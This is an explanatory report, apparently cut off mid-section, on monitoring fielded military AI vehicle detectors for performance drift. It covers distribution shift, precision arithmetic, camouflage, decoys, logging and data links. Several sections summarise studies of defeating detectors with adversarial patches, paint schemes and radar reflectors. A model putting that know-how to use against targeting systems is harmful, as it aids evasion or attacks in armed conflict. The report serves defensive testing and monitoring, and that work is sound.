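# Monitoring fielded military AI for performance drift

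## What performance drift is and why fielded military AI is prone to it

Performance drift is a change, usually a fall, in the accuracy of an artificial intelligence (AI) model over time or between places, even though the model stays the same. It affects armed forces because they train models on data from one set of conditions and use them in others. A model that finds vehicles well in video from one region may miss many in another, and it may work less well in January than it did in June. Monitoring for drift means judging a fielded model's accuracy from operational data, meaning the sensor recordings, model outputs, operator actions and outcomes that accumulate during real use.

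Much of the theory comes from civilian work, especially on medical AI, where models lose accuracy as patients and clinical practice change. Military testers now treat the problem as a normal part of a model's life. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) traces drift to new missions, to an adversary's response to friendly tactics and to general changes in the world. (The department has also gone by the name Department of War since 2025; the older name stands throughout.)

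### A vehicle detector from training to use

To build a model that finds vehicles in drone video, for example, engineers collect frames from past flights, and annotators draw a box round every vehicle they can find. Each box is a label, which records an annotator's judgement of the right answer and may be wrong. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its boxes closely match the annotators' boxes. The engineers keep some labelled frames out of training, then run the finished model on them and count the errors. If the count is acceptable, they freeze the parameters and install the model on the drone or at its ground station.

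Most current models do not learn in the field, according to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), part of a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF). They apply the same calculation to every frame they receive, but the data varies with sensor noise, dropouts, faulty equipment and the weather.

In use, the detector picks out regions of each frame that might hold a vehicle, the candidates, and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software draws a box for the operator wherever the score passes a set threshold. Scoring the model means comparing those boxes with the ground truth, meaning what was really there. A box on a real vehicle is a true positive and a box on anything else is a false positive, or false alarm. A real vehicle without a box is a false negative. Two measures follow:

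- Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct: true positives divided by all detections.
- Recall is the share of real objects that the model detects: true positives divided by all real vehicles.

Raising the threshold usually removes false alarms but also loses some real vehicles, so precision tends to rise as recall falls. Which error is worse depends on the mission. Accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of all outputs that are correct, can be very misleading when targets are rare. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. It would be right 99.99999 percent of the time but useless, because it would never warn of an attack.

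An AI model can perform much worse in a place it was not trained on. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, a study funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained four car detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on photographs of Utah. They measured performance with AP50, which combines precision at every level of recall into one score out of 100. All four detectors scored at least 25.7 points lower than the same designs trained on Utah images, although both sets of photographs had a resolution of 12.5 centimetres per pixel.

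The loss was smaller on an easier task. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three models to name the type of scene in an aerial image. The models were right on 97 to 99 percent of held-out images from the dataset they were trained on and on 84 to 93 percent of images from two other datasets. Both studies show that an unchanged model can lose this much accuracy, but they do not isolate the cause, because they compare collections of still photographs that differ in many ways at once. Neither follows one system through a deployment. Simulation is one way to isolate the cause. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images in which the weather varies and the general setting stays constant.

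### Three kinds of distribution shift

The usual cause of drift is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Let X stand for the input, here a patch of image, and Y for the truth about it, vehicle or no vehicle. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each kind of image occurs together with each truth. A shift has happened when P(X,Y) in the field differs from P(X,Y) in training. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

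P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

where P(Y|X) is the probability of a given truth once the image is known. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, sort shifts by which factor changes and which holds still.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, dust and low sun might appear in more of the footage, but a truck seen through dust should still be labeled a truck. The model may have been trained on few such images.

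Label shift is a change in how often targets occur. P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, so vehicles look as they always did but there are many more or fewer of them. Guan and colleagues give the medical example of a diagnostic model built when a disease was rare and used during an outbreak.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each label given an image, and it can happen even if the images stay the same. Suppose a model separates military from civilian vehicles, and an armed group starts moving its fighters in white pickup trucks that annotators had always labelled civilian. The correct label for an image of one of these trucks is now military.

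Field conditions usually mix these types of shift, and an enemy can deliberately cause one by hiding vehicles or building decoys. The distinction still matters for monitoring because a pure concept shift leaves P(X) unchanged, so detecting it requires fresh labels rather than a comparison of old and new images. Covariate shift does show up in the images, but it may not reduce accuracy, since the rule the model learned may also hold for the new inputs. A detected shift is therefore a reason to check accuracy, but it is not in itself a measurement of drift.

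### A fixed model whose precision halves

Label shift can ruin a model's usefulness with no change in how the model treats any single image. Suppose the vehicle detector has a recall of 0.9 and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the candidates that are not vehicles. If a fraction π of the candidates are real, then

precision = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.01(1 − π))

The table applies this to 10,000 candidates in a busy area, where one in ten is real, and 10,000 in an empty area, where one in a hundred is real.

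| | 10% real | 1% real |
|---|---|---|
| Real vehicles | 1,000 | 100 |
| Real vehicles detected | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Precision | 900/990, about 91% | 90/189, about 48% |
| Accuracy (all outputs) | 98.1% | 98.9% |

An operator who moves with the system from the busy area to the empty one finds that half the boxes are now wrong. Recall is unchanged, and overall accuracy is slightly higher because the empty area has more easy negatives. If one in a thousand candidates were a real vehicle, precision would be about 8 percent.

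The confidence scores also become unreliable. A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that detections scored 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time. If a model is calibrated where 10 percent of candidates are real vehicles, then by Bayes' rule the same image with the same score of 0.8 would be a real vehicle only about 27 percent of the time where 1 percent are. Guan and colleagues report a similar pattern in medicine, where models that predicted kidney injury kept their ability to rank patients by risk over nine years while their risk estimates became less accurate.

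Differences in frequency of this size are realistic. In the training images that Fang and colleagues used, about 6 percent of tiles from DOTA, a public collection of aerial images, contained a car, compared with 1.3 percent in Selwyn and 0.7 percent in Utah. Part of that gap probably reflects how each collection was assembled, but assembly also affects how often targets appear in military training sets, because analysts have reason to fill them with footage that contains targets. In practice, a new area also brings new backgrounds, so the false-alarm rate would rarely stay at exactly 1 percent.

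### Why testing before fielding cannot settle later accuracy

The example shows that precision depends on both the model and the data it is run on. A test result holds for data like the test data, and nobody can collect next year's data in advance.

Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, also judge it infeasible to test every possible input, and say that for many test inputs there is no reliable way to know the right answer. Engineers can test a conventional system at some points and infer its behaviour in between. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains that this fails for machine learning because small changes in input can change the output chaotically and no underlying theory supports the inference.

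Choosing test data is also difficult. The Department of Defense warns that test results may not apply to later operating conditions if the data are too similar to the training data, and that the model may fail without testers learning anything if the data are too different. There are generally no measures of how well a dataset matches the expected operating environment, so experts have to judge this themselves.

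Operational testing, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) now regulates for AI-enabled systems, comes closer to real use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) defines it as measuring whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in the environment planned for it. A new tasking or a change of season can take the system out of that environment within weeks. Early testing still catches gross faults and supplies the baseline for later comparison. Performance can also decay slowly. Guan and colleagues cite a study of hospital-mortality models, based on 1.83 million discharge records, in which models could stay effective for more than a year before gradual decline made retraining necessary. Unlike military systems, however, hospital models do not face an opponent who is trying to make them fail.

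When a model fails, it produces no error message. Ordinary software often stops or reports a fault when it receives input it cannot handle, but a detector outputs scores for any image, and it reports false alarms in the same format as correct detections. Operators can notice falling precision because they see the wrong boxes, but falling recall gives them nothing to react to because the detector draws no box around a vehicle it misses. Guan and colleagues call this kind of gradual decline a "soft failure" and warn that it can go unnoticed without continuous monitoring.

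### The monitoring loop

Performance drift produces no error message, so operators need monitoring to find and correct it. Monitoring is a cycle of seven steps: record, send, label, estimate, alarm, diagnose and correct. Most of these steps are already hard for civilian operators. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gathers the obstacles from three workshops and 87 papers. The report mainly covers generative AI, but many of the obstacles also apply to a vehicle detector, and military use adds to them.

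Recording means storing the model's inputs and outputs, ideally with the model version, place and time. The Department of Defense notes that the necessary instrumentation may serve no operational purpose on any one mission, so designers have to balance it against other demands, which on a small drone include weight, power and storage. The records must then reach the people who can analyse them. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues of logs scattered across distributed infrastructure, and asked how anyone could monitor an air-gapped system, one with no connection to outside networks. Military units may routinely work without such a connection, or over radio links that an enemy is jamming.

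Labelling is often the main bottleneck. Even in health care, labels from after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). A hospital usually learns eventually whether a patient was ill, but an air force may never learn whether a shape under the trees was a truck. An analyst who labels the frame afterwards may have only the same poor image to work from.

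Scarce labels weaken the next step, estimating current accuracy. In the empty area, where 1 percent of candidates are real, analysts checking the detector's recall of 0.9 would have to label about 10,000 randomly sampled candidates to find 100 real vehicles. Even then, their estimate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so they could easily miss a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.86.

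A monitor needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. If labels are available, the rule can be that measured performance has dropped more than a fixed amount below its level at validation. Without labels, monitors compare a batch of recent inputs or outputs with a reference set and raise an alarm when the difference passes a limit. Almansour and Tonguz tried batches of 16, 32 and 64 images and found that larger ones generally made shifts easier to detect. Larger batches also take longer to collect, and a drone that sends back one usable image a minute would need more than an hour to fill the largest. Someone must also choose the limit. The Department of Defense's guidebook advises testers and users to set thresholds that trigger intervention. But Lugo and Davis's *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) traces an imaginary AI programme through the department's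 software-buying rules and finds weak or absent direction on retraining triggers and on managing drift.

Diagnosing drift means finding out what changed. A dirty lens, a new region and deliberate deception can all lower the same performance score, but they call for different responses. The National Academies advise fitting fielded systems with instruments that warn users of unexpected degradation, partly because degradation may be a sign of an attack, which people monitoring civilian systems seldom have to suspect from the start.

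The last step is to choose a response. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), on the software development life cycle (SDLC), lists the options as continuing, retraining, rolling back to an earlier version, switching to a fallback or escalating to someone with more authority. If the only problem is that targets have become rarer, raising the threshold may be enough. Retraining is slower, the model can lose old skills as it learns new ones, and an enemy may have planted some of the field data. Testers then need to check that the new version can still do what the old one could. Under the Department of Defense's guidance, the new version may also need fresh validation and, for weapons covered by the department's autonomy directive, recertification. Test teams that a conventional programme might disband after fielding therefore have to stay in place, with a budget, for as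 long as the model is in use.

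## How weather, terrain and enemy adaptation change what a model sees

Knowing what tends to change in the field, and how quickly, makes it easier to diagnose a fall in accuracy. Some causes of distribution shift, like fog, pass within hours. Others, like an enemy's disguise, last until the enemy finds a better one. The table sorts the main causes by speed and intent, with rough times.

| Cause | Usual speed | Intent | What changes in the image |
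|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Minutes to days | None | Fog, snow or glare hides targets |
| Season | Weeks to months | None | Foliage, ground cover and light |
| New theatre | At once | None | Backgrounds and types of vehicle |
| New sensor or flying height | At once | None | Size, colour and sharpness of targets |
| Worn sensor | Weeks to months | None | Noise, blur and dirt |
| Battle damage | Days to weeks | By-product of fighting | Missing turrets, burnt hulls |
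| Enemy adaptation | Hours to weeks | Deliberate | Covers, paint, decoys, new habits |

### Changes that nobody intends

Bad weather mainly makes a detector miss objects. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, measured this in simulated city scenes where a camera watches for small drones. They rendered the same flight paths from the same camera positions in clear and bad weather, then ran a family of standard detectors on both. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points on average, and fog by 12.7 points. The share of false alarms among the detections hardly changed, so an operator would have little reason to suspect the model.

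Training a detector on snowy footage may not make it reliable in snow. Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023), in *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, filmed cars from a drone 120 to 250 metres above northern Sweden, mostly in snowy conditions. They trained detectors on part of the footage and tested them on the rest, and the main models found only 22 to 48 percent of the cars. One of these designs found at least 90 percent on two other aerial collections without extreme weather. Those collections differ in other ways, but such low recall after training on snow suggests that many of the cars were barely visible. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) reports that the US military's Project Maven, which searches imagery for military objects, identified 30 percent of tanks in snow, compared with about 60 percent overall.

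New terrain can make a model worse at detecting one type of target but not another. *The MONET dataset* (2023) contains thermal drone footage of a runway and a dirt road. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, had an AP50 of 67.5 on the dirt road when trained there, but 44.5 when trained at the runway. On a stricter score that also rewards well-fitted boxes, the same change in training site lowered its result for people from 15.2 to 1.5 but left its result for vehicles at about 29. A unit that checked only vehicles would have missed that the model had nearly stopped finding people, including any civilians near a target.

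Sensors and flying height change how large a target looks. In one of Lenhard and colleagues' tests on real images, a specialised detector missed 3 percent of large drones and 74 percent of the smallest. Air defences that force a surveillance drone to fly higher could therefore reduce recall without anyone disguising a vehicle. Looking from too close can also cause errors. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a desert test in which a detector trained on satellite images labelled a Jeep as a truck from high up and as a building from close range. Sensor wear is slower and usually affects one platform at a time, so if one drone's results fall while others over the same ground hold steady, its sensor is the likely cause.

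Battle damage changes how a vehicle looks and can change how a model should classify it. A burnt-out tank without its turret looks unlike the intact tanks in the training set, and it may no longer be a target. Wrecks also accumulate along a static front, where a detector may keep flagging them. Crews in Ukraine have welded cages and metal sheets onto vehicles to protect them from drones, and these additions also hide the outline that a detector learned.

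### Why deliberate change is different

Weather takes no account of where a model is weak, but an enemy can. Suppose a detector's recall is 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30 under five conditions. If the five occur equally often by chance, average recall is 0.71. If they are five ways of covering a vehicle and the enemy can afford any of them, it has every reason to choose the last, and recall will be 0.30. In general:

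recall under chance = Σ pₖrₖ

recall against a well-informed enemy = min rₖ

where rₖ is recall under condition k and pₖ is how often that condition occurs. A test that averages over several types of camouflage will therefore overstate accuracy against an enemy who has found the most effective one.

Retraining might raise recall on the fifth cover to 0.80. The fourth cover, at 0.70, would then have the lowest recall, and the enemy could switch to it or try something new. The enemy would not need access to the model, because crews can see which vehicles drones hit and copy the covers on those that survive. Real armies have poor information and limited materials, so recall will usually be between the average and the minimum.

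In a well-known example of enemy adaptation, Russian crews laid car tyres across the wings of strategic bombers. Observers first saw this at the Engels-2 air base in autumn 2023, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. In DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, Moore compared the time needed to throw tyres on an aircraft with the time needed to train a model. In 2024 the command was looking for software that would let its analysts build a new model in seven days or less.

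Moore also described a case of concept shift, in which the enemy doesn't need a disguise. A model may be very good at finding a red Toyota, but if the enemy changes cars every day, analysts may next need it to find a white van or a black pickup.

A similar contest over paint became public in June 2026, when The War Zone described Russian trucks with white stripes or swirls over their dark green paint. Ukraine was then sending drones against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin argued in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the trucks no longer resemble the images a model learned from. He thought developers would need thousands of images of painted trucks to retrain it, after which Russia could change the paint again. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's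 defence technology platform, said that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukrainian developers keep adapting, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*.

These accounts rest on photographs and expert opinion, and none gives a detection rate. The paint may do little against some drones. In RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an analyst at the British defence institute said the paint's effect depends on the drones' sensors and algorithms, and on whether they also carry thermal cameras.

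How long a model stays degraded depends partly on monitoring. Suppose an enemy changes its covers every 30 days, and developers need 7 days to train and deliver a new model. If they notice the change after 14 days, the model is degraded for 21 of those 30 days, compared with 9 if they notice after 2 days.

### Decoys and false confirmation

Decoys cause false alarms rather than misses. Those in Ukraine range from wooden frames under canvas to inflatable tanks that imitate heat and radar signatures, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), citing *Forbes*. Decoys have also had to become more realistic. Britain sent Ukraine flat-packed, lifelike copies of tanks and air defence systems when Russian drones and satellites could tell traditional inflatables from real equipment, Euromaidan Press (2025) reported, citing *The Times*. Russia has fitted fake missiles to some of its Shahed attack drones,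 which could draw defenders towards less dangerous targets, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*.

Most of these reports describe decoys that people mistook for real equipment, and do not show that a model made the same mistake. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point nevertheless argues that medium-quality decoys are worth having against weapons with automatic recognition, partly because these weapons have limited processing power.

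Decoys can also corrupt the record that monitors use to score a model. Russia published video of what it called a strike on two Patriot air defence launchers, but Ukraine's air force commander said the missile had hit decoys, Kyiv Post reported. If an analyst records such a strike as a correct detection, the model's measured precision rises when it should fall.

### How much ordinary camouflage costs a detector

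*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) tested how ordinary camouflage on military vehicles affects their detection. The team, mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncovered vehicle. They then tested it on photographs of seven of those types, 190 without camouflage and 303 with it. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which is out of 100 and averages over vehicle types and over increasingly strict requirements for how closely each predicted box fits the vehicle.

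They also tried to reverse the loss without training the detector on photographs of real camouflage. They used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to copies of the training photographs, and these copies made up a quarter of the new training mix.

| Test photographs | Trained on uncovered vehicles | With edited photographs added |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
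| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 75.4 | 70.9 |

Camouflage lowered the detector's score by about 30 points, and the edited images recovered 13 of them. Foliage and netting lowered it most, which Stein and colleagues attribute to how they break up a vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral covers, which armies use to hide vehicles from several kinds of sensor, left the shape largely intact. The editing model imitated these covers poorly at first. After the researchers tuned it on 14 pairs of images and increased the share of edited photographs to half, the score for multi-spectral covers rose to 79.8, but the score for all camouflage fell to 64.9. Preparing a detector for one type of camouflage can therefore make it less accurate on others.

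The vehicles in these photographs were mostly close to the camera and easy to see, so the hard part was telling similar types apart. The results do not show how often a drone would overlook a covered tank from high altitude. They also come from one detector and a small set of web photographs. Even so, they suggest developers can begin to adapt a model to a new disguise before collecting thousands of pictures of it, provided they know what it looks like.

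### How an average hides covered tanks

A new disguise usually spreads gradually, and while few vehicles have it, overall recall falls much less than recall on the disguised vehicles. Suppose a detector's recall on an enemy's tanks is 0.85, and the enemy starts using a cover that reduces it to 0.25. If 20 of its 100 tanks have the cover, the detector finds 5 of those and 68 of the other 80, so overall recall is still 0.73.

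| Share of tanks with the cover | Overall recall | Covered tanks as a share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 0.73 | 7% |
| 60% | 0.49 | 31% |

At 5 percent, overall recall has fallen by only three points, which a check on 100 labelled tanks would probably miss. At 20 percent, the fall is large enough to notice, but a monitor who sees only overall recall might blame the weather.

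People who review only the model's detections will see few covered tanks, because the model misses most of them. When 20 percent of tanks have the cover, only about one detection in fifteen is of a covered tank (last column). Reviewers therefore need to search some footage where the model found nothing.

Scoring the groups separately makes the problem obvious. Finding only 5 of 20 covered tanks would be extremely unlikely if recall on them were still 0.85, so even this small sample is enough to raise an alarm. But separate scoring requires records of whether each tank has a cover, and a new disguise has no category in the records until somebody notices it.

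### Whether laboratory attacks work in the field

Researchers have also used computers to design printed patterns, called adversarial patches, that make a detector fail. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) proposed them for aircraft, which are hard to hide quickly under nets. If the software misses the aircraft, it never forwards the image to an operator. Such patches often work very well when pasted into digital images, but how well they work outdoors is disputed.

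Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, provide the strongest evidence that adversarial patches do not work in the field. Their larger patches cut one detector's mean average precision from 45 to 0 and another's from 71 to 2 when pasted digitally into test images. The team then printed patches up to 1.2 metres square, put them on a Jeep and on the ground, and filmed 22 drone videos in the Californian desert, mostly from about 120 metres up. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. Scale was probably the reason, because shrinking a digital patch by about a tenth removed its effect in one example. They concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated, but warned that they had limited resources and had not explored the possibilities systematically.

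In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) found that the effect of 24 patches for cars, vans, trucks and buses depended strongly on how opaque the patches were. A patch bold enough to fool the software may be easy for a person to see, and Van Etten questions whether it counts as camouflage.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) describes outdoor attacks on a car detector and calls them "a realistic threat", although their strength varied with light, weather, season and distance. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports results from heights of 40 and 60 metres. At 40 metres, a printed patch on a car's roof reduced the detector's confidence score to between 20 and 34 percent of normal. Patches around the car, which had reduced scores the most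 in digital tests, reduced the score only to between 43 and 75 percent of normal. The two papers may not be independent evidence, because Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results cites an earlier work and both papers use patches placed around the car.

A lower score does not always mean a missed vehicle. A car that normally scores 0.9 would score between about 0.18 and 0.67 across that range, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it in some cases and still detect it in others. Woo and Lee also assume that the attacker knows the detector's internal workings, which an enemy may not.

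Distance may explain much of the disagreement. The two outdoor tests used roof patches of similar size, but the RAND team filmed from two to three times the distance. On this evidence, patches are a greater concern for small drones close to their targets than for surveillance aircraft high above them. An enemy may not need a computed pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital test, a random pattern on the roof reduced the detector's mAP from 56 to 20, compared with 6 for the computed one. Hartnett and colleagues point out that a patch is mainly of interest if it works better than cheap, existing ways to hide a vehicle.

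The evidence for radar comes entirely from simulation. Synthetic aperture radar builds images from microwave echoes and works at night and through cloud, so it avoids many of the weather problems cameras have. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who places metal reflectors on and around a target without knowing the radar's viewing direction. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the model, the attacker fooled a target classifier 69.1 percent of the time. *SAIPAS* states that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar system. If one did work, people might be slow to notice, because radar images are harder to read than photographs and analysts rely more on software to interpret them.

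## Moving operational data from the platform to the people who monitor it

Analysts can notice a new disguise or a worn sensor only if records from the field reach them. How soon they arrive depends on what the platform stores and how the data travels. A surveillance drone can record tens of gigabytes in one flight, but its radio link may carry only a small part of that.

### What to log with each output

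A log needs enough detail for an analyst to work out later why the model was wrong. For the vehicle detector, the main fields are:

| Field | What an analyst cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and threshold | Tell a faulty update from a change in the field |
| Time | Match a detection with weather, other sensors or later reports |
| Place | Separate a local problem from a general decline |
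| Sensor and its settings | Separate a badly set camera from a new kind of scene |
| Confidence score | Check calibration or try out another threshold |
| Operator action | Know whether anyone accepted, dismissed or even saw the box |
| Link to the recording | Look at the image again and label it |

Suppose precision has been 90 percent, and analysts then review 400 detections from one week and find only 300 correct. Half of the detections came from drones that had just received a new model version. If the log includes the version, the analysts can see that the old one was right 180 times out of 200 and the new one 120 times out of 200, so they can roll back the update. Without the version, they have only the average of 75 percent, and they might wrongly blame a change in terrain and spend weeks retraining the model for it.

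The log should also include candidates that scored below the threshold, which the operator never saw, and a regular entry to show that the camera and model were running. Otherwise an hour without entries could mean empty ground, a model that missed everything or a camera that was off.

Even with a complete log, analysts cannot separate the effects of causes that always occur together. If every drone received the new version on the day it moved to a new valley, analysts would need to run both versions on the same stored footage to separate the effect of the version from that of the valley, so some recordings are worth keeping as well as the logs.

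Existing standards cover many of these fields. The Motion Imagery Standards Board develops standards for US defence and intelligence video and for NATO. One carries data about the aircraft and its sensor, and another carries detections, as the video software company ImpleoTV (2025) explains. ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags* lists the detection standard's fields, including time, source sensor, field of view, target location, confidence and algorithm. No field in the list records what the operator did, so a force that wants this information must log it separately. The US Navy has a use for such information. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, seeks algorithms that adapt to new environments by learning from operators' decisions.

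The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends recording a system's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. These records help engineers distinguish coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors. The guidebook warns that the volume of data may be overwhelming. For operational testing, the department requires plans that use data and model versioning to trace changes in a model's inputs or outputs.

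Poor records also make retraining less effective. Brower-Sinning explains in *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models* that common automatic methods refit the old model to new data without any information about why it was performing poorly. The new version may therefore perform poorly too.

### How long the data takes to send

Suppose a drone records 20 hours of video at 5 megabits per second (Mbit/s), and its detector writes ten 200-byte log entries a second. The drone has a 1 Mbit/s link that nothing else is using. The video comes to 20 × 3,600 × 5 = 360,000 megabits, or 45 gigabytes (GB), and would take 100 hours to send.

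| Data from one flight | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| All video | 45 GB | 100 hours |
| All detection logs | 144 MB | 19 minutes |
| 1,000 still frames of 200 KB | 200 MB | 27 minutes |
| 20 hourly summaries of 5 KB | 100 KB | Under 1 second |

If the drone flew for 20 hours every day, it could never send all its video, because the link carries at most 10.8 GB a day. If jamming left the link working a tenth of the time, the logs would take just over three hours to send and the video about six weeks.

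Ships face the same problem. Chris Cleary, then the US Navy's principal cyber adviser, said that getting information at sea is always a challenge, according to Defense One's *The Navy is drowning in data it doesn’t know what to do with* (2023). The Navy had begun to use satellite services such as Starlink, but Cleary said it was also struggling to decide which data was important.

A force can respond by checking the model on the platform, carrying all recordings to a central store, or sending only logs and selected samples. It can also use a federated scheme, in which units keep their recordings and share statistics or model updates. The table compares these options, with data amounts based on the flight above.

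| | On the platform | Central | Mixed | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds | Hours to months | About 46 minutes | Depends on local reviewers |
| Data sent | None, or a short alert | 45 GB | 344 MB | Under 1 MB for statistics |
| If the enemy jams the link | Checks continue | Crews can still carry drives | Logs wait in a queue | Local checks continue, but totals go out of date |
| If the enemy captures the platform | Model and reference data at risk | Full recordings at risk until unloaded | Unsent recordings at risk | Local recordings at risk |
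| What it misses | Errors that nobody on the scene can check | Flights that never return | Errors outside the samples | The images behind a bad result |

### Monitoring on the platform

Software on the platform itself can run the comparison with a reference set and alert the crew directly. It can also flag single unusual images. The recordings never travel over a network, which makes them harder to intercept. But a small drone has little computing power to spare, and its software cannot compare results with those of other drones over the same ground. If the drone then overwrites its recordings, nobody can investigate the alert.

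Ships have more room for computers. In March 2026 Applied Intuition announced that it had delivered the US Navy's first Data Edge Collection Kit (DefenseScoop, *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development*, 2026). The kit continuously collects sensor data, processes it on board and uses it to update other systems on the ship. The programme is new, and the description comes mainly from the company. If ships do update their own software, their models could gradually diverge, and analysts on shore would need accurate version records to compare them.

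### Central collection and the P-8 case

In central collection, the platform records everything, and when it returns, technicians copy its drives to a secure network. Annotators can then search the footage for vehicles that the model missed, and engineers can run any version of the model on it. However, the stored data becomes a valuable target for spies, and the sample is biased towards platforms that survive. If drones tend to crash or get shot down in conditions where the model also fails, analysts will see too few of those failures.

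Central collection is also impossible if crews erase the data first. Crews on US P-8 submarine-hunting patrol aircraft wiped the hard drives after each mission, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. Maven staff discovered this when they tried to build an algorithm to detect submarines. They obtained P-8 data after some resistance from the Navy, and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from other sources, including port cameras, buoys and destroyers.

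The review does not give a reason for the wiping, although it would protect secrets if an adversary obtained an aircraft or drive. The immediate problem was a lack of training data, but the practice would also have prevented monitoring, because nobody could have gone back to a flight's data to check whether a model had missed a submarine. The account is hard to verify because the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, as Lawfare notes. Manson did conduct more than 200 interviews, according to W. W. Norton, which published the book, *Project Maven*.

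The Navy's MH-60R helicopter community took the opposite approach and worked with Project Maven to save everything its aircraft recorded. In 2020 its weapons school on the Pacific coast developed a way to copy the data to a rugged, suitcase-sized device that holds 80 terabytes. After a deployment, crews would ship the device to have its data uploaded to a classified cloud. In *The Dawn of Algorithmic Warfare*, naval officer Alexander Buck described trials on an aircraft carrier and on a destroyer, where a much smaller team has to do the work.

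A full device that spends a week in transit moves data at an average of about 1,000 Mbit/s, a thousand times faster than the drone's link. But recordings from the first week of a six-month deployment would be about half a year old when they arrived. An enemy that changed its covers every 30 days could have changed them five or six times by then.

Faster work on shore removes only part of this delay for underwater drones. Communication is limited under water, so large recordings may have to wait until a crew recovers the vehicle. The Navy's Project AMMO retrains models that help these drones find mines. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, found that the project cut the time for a model update from six months to a few days, Verdict reported. Those times don't measure the models' accuracy. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for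 training underwater drones* reports that the Navy signed a $99.7 million contract in 2026 with Domino Data Lab, one of the companies involved in the project.

Britain's Royal Air Force also flies the P-8, and it keeps the data at the aircraft's base. Toby Milwright, a manager at RAF Lossiemouth in Scotland, told Technology Magazine (2025) that it was better to store and process bulk data there than to overload networks by sending it elsewhere. Milwright also wanted the operations teams who collected the data to tag it, because they understand how it was produced. Local tagging could preserve details that a distant annotator would have to guess, such as why a crew changed a sensor's settings.

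### Mixed schemes and the choice of samples

In a mixed scheme, the drone sends its logs during or soon after the flight, followed by a limited number of frames. It keeps the full recording for a set period in case analysts ask for part of it. Short transmissions are safer because an enemy can locate a drone by its radio signals.

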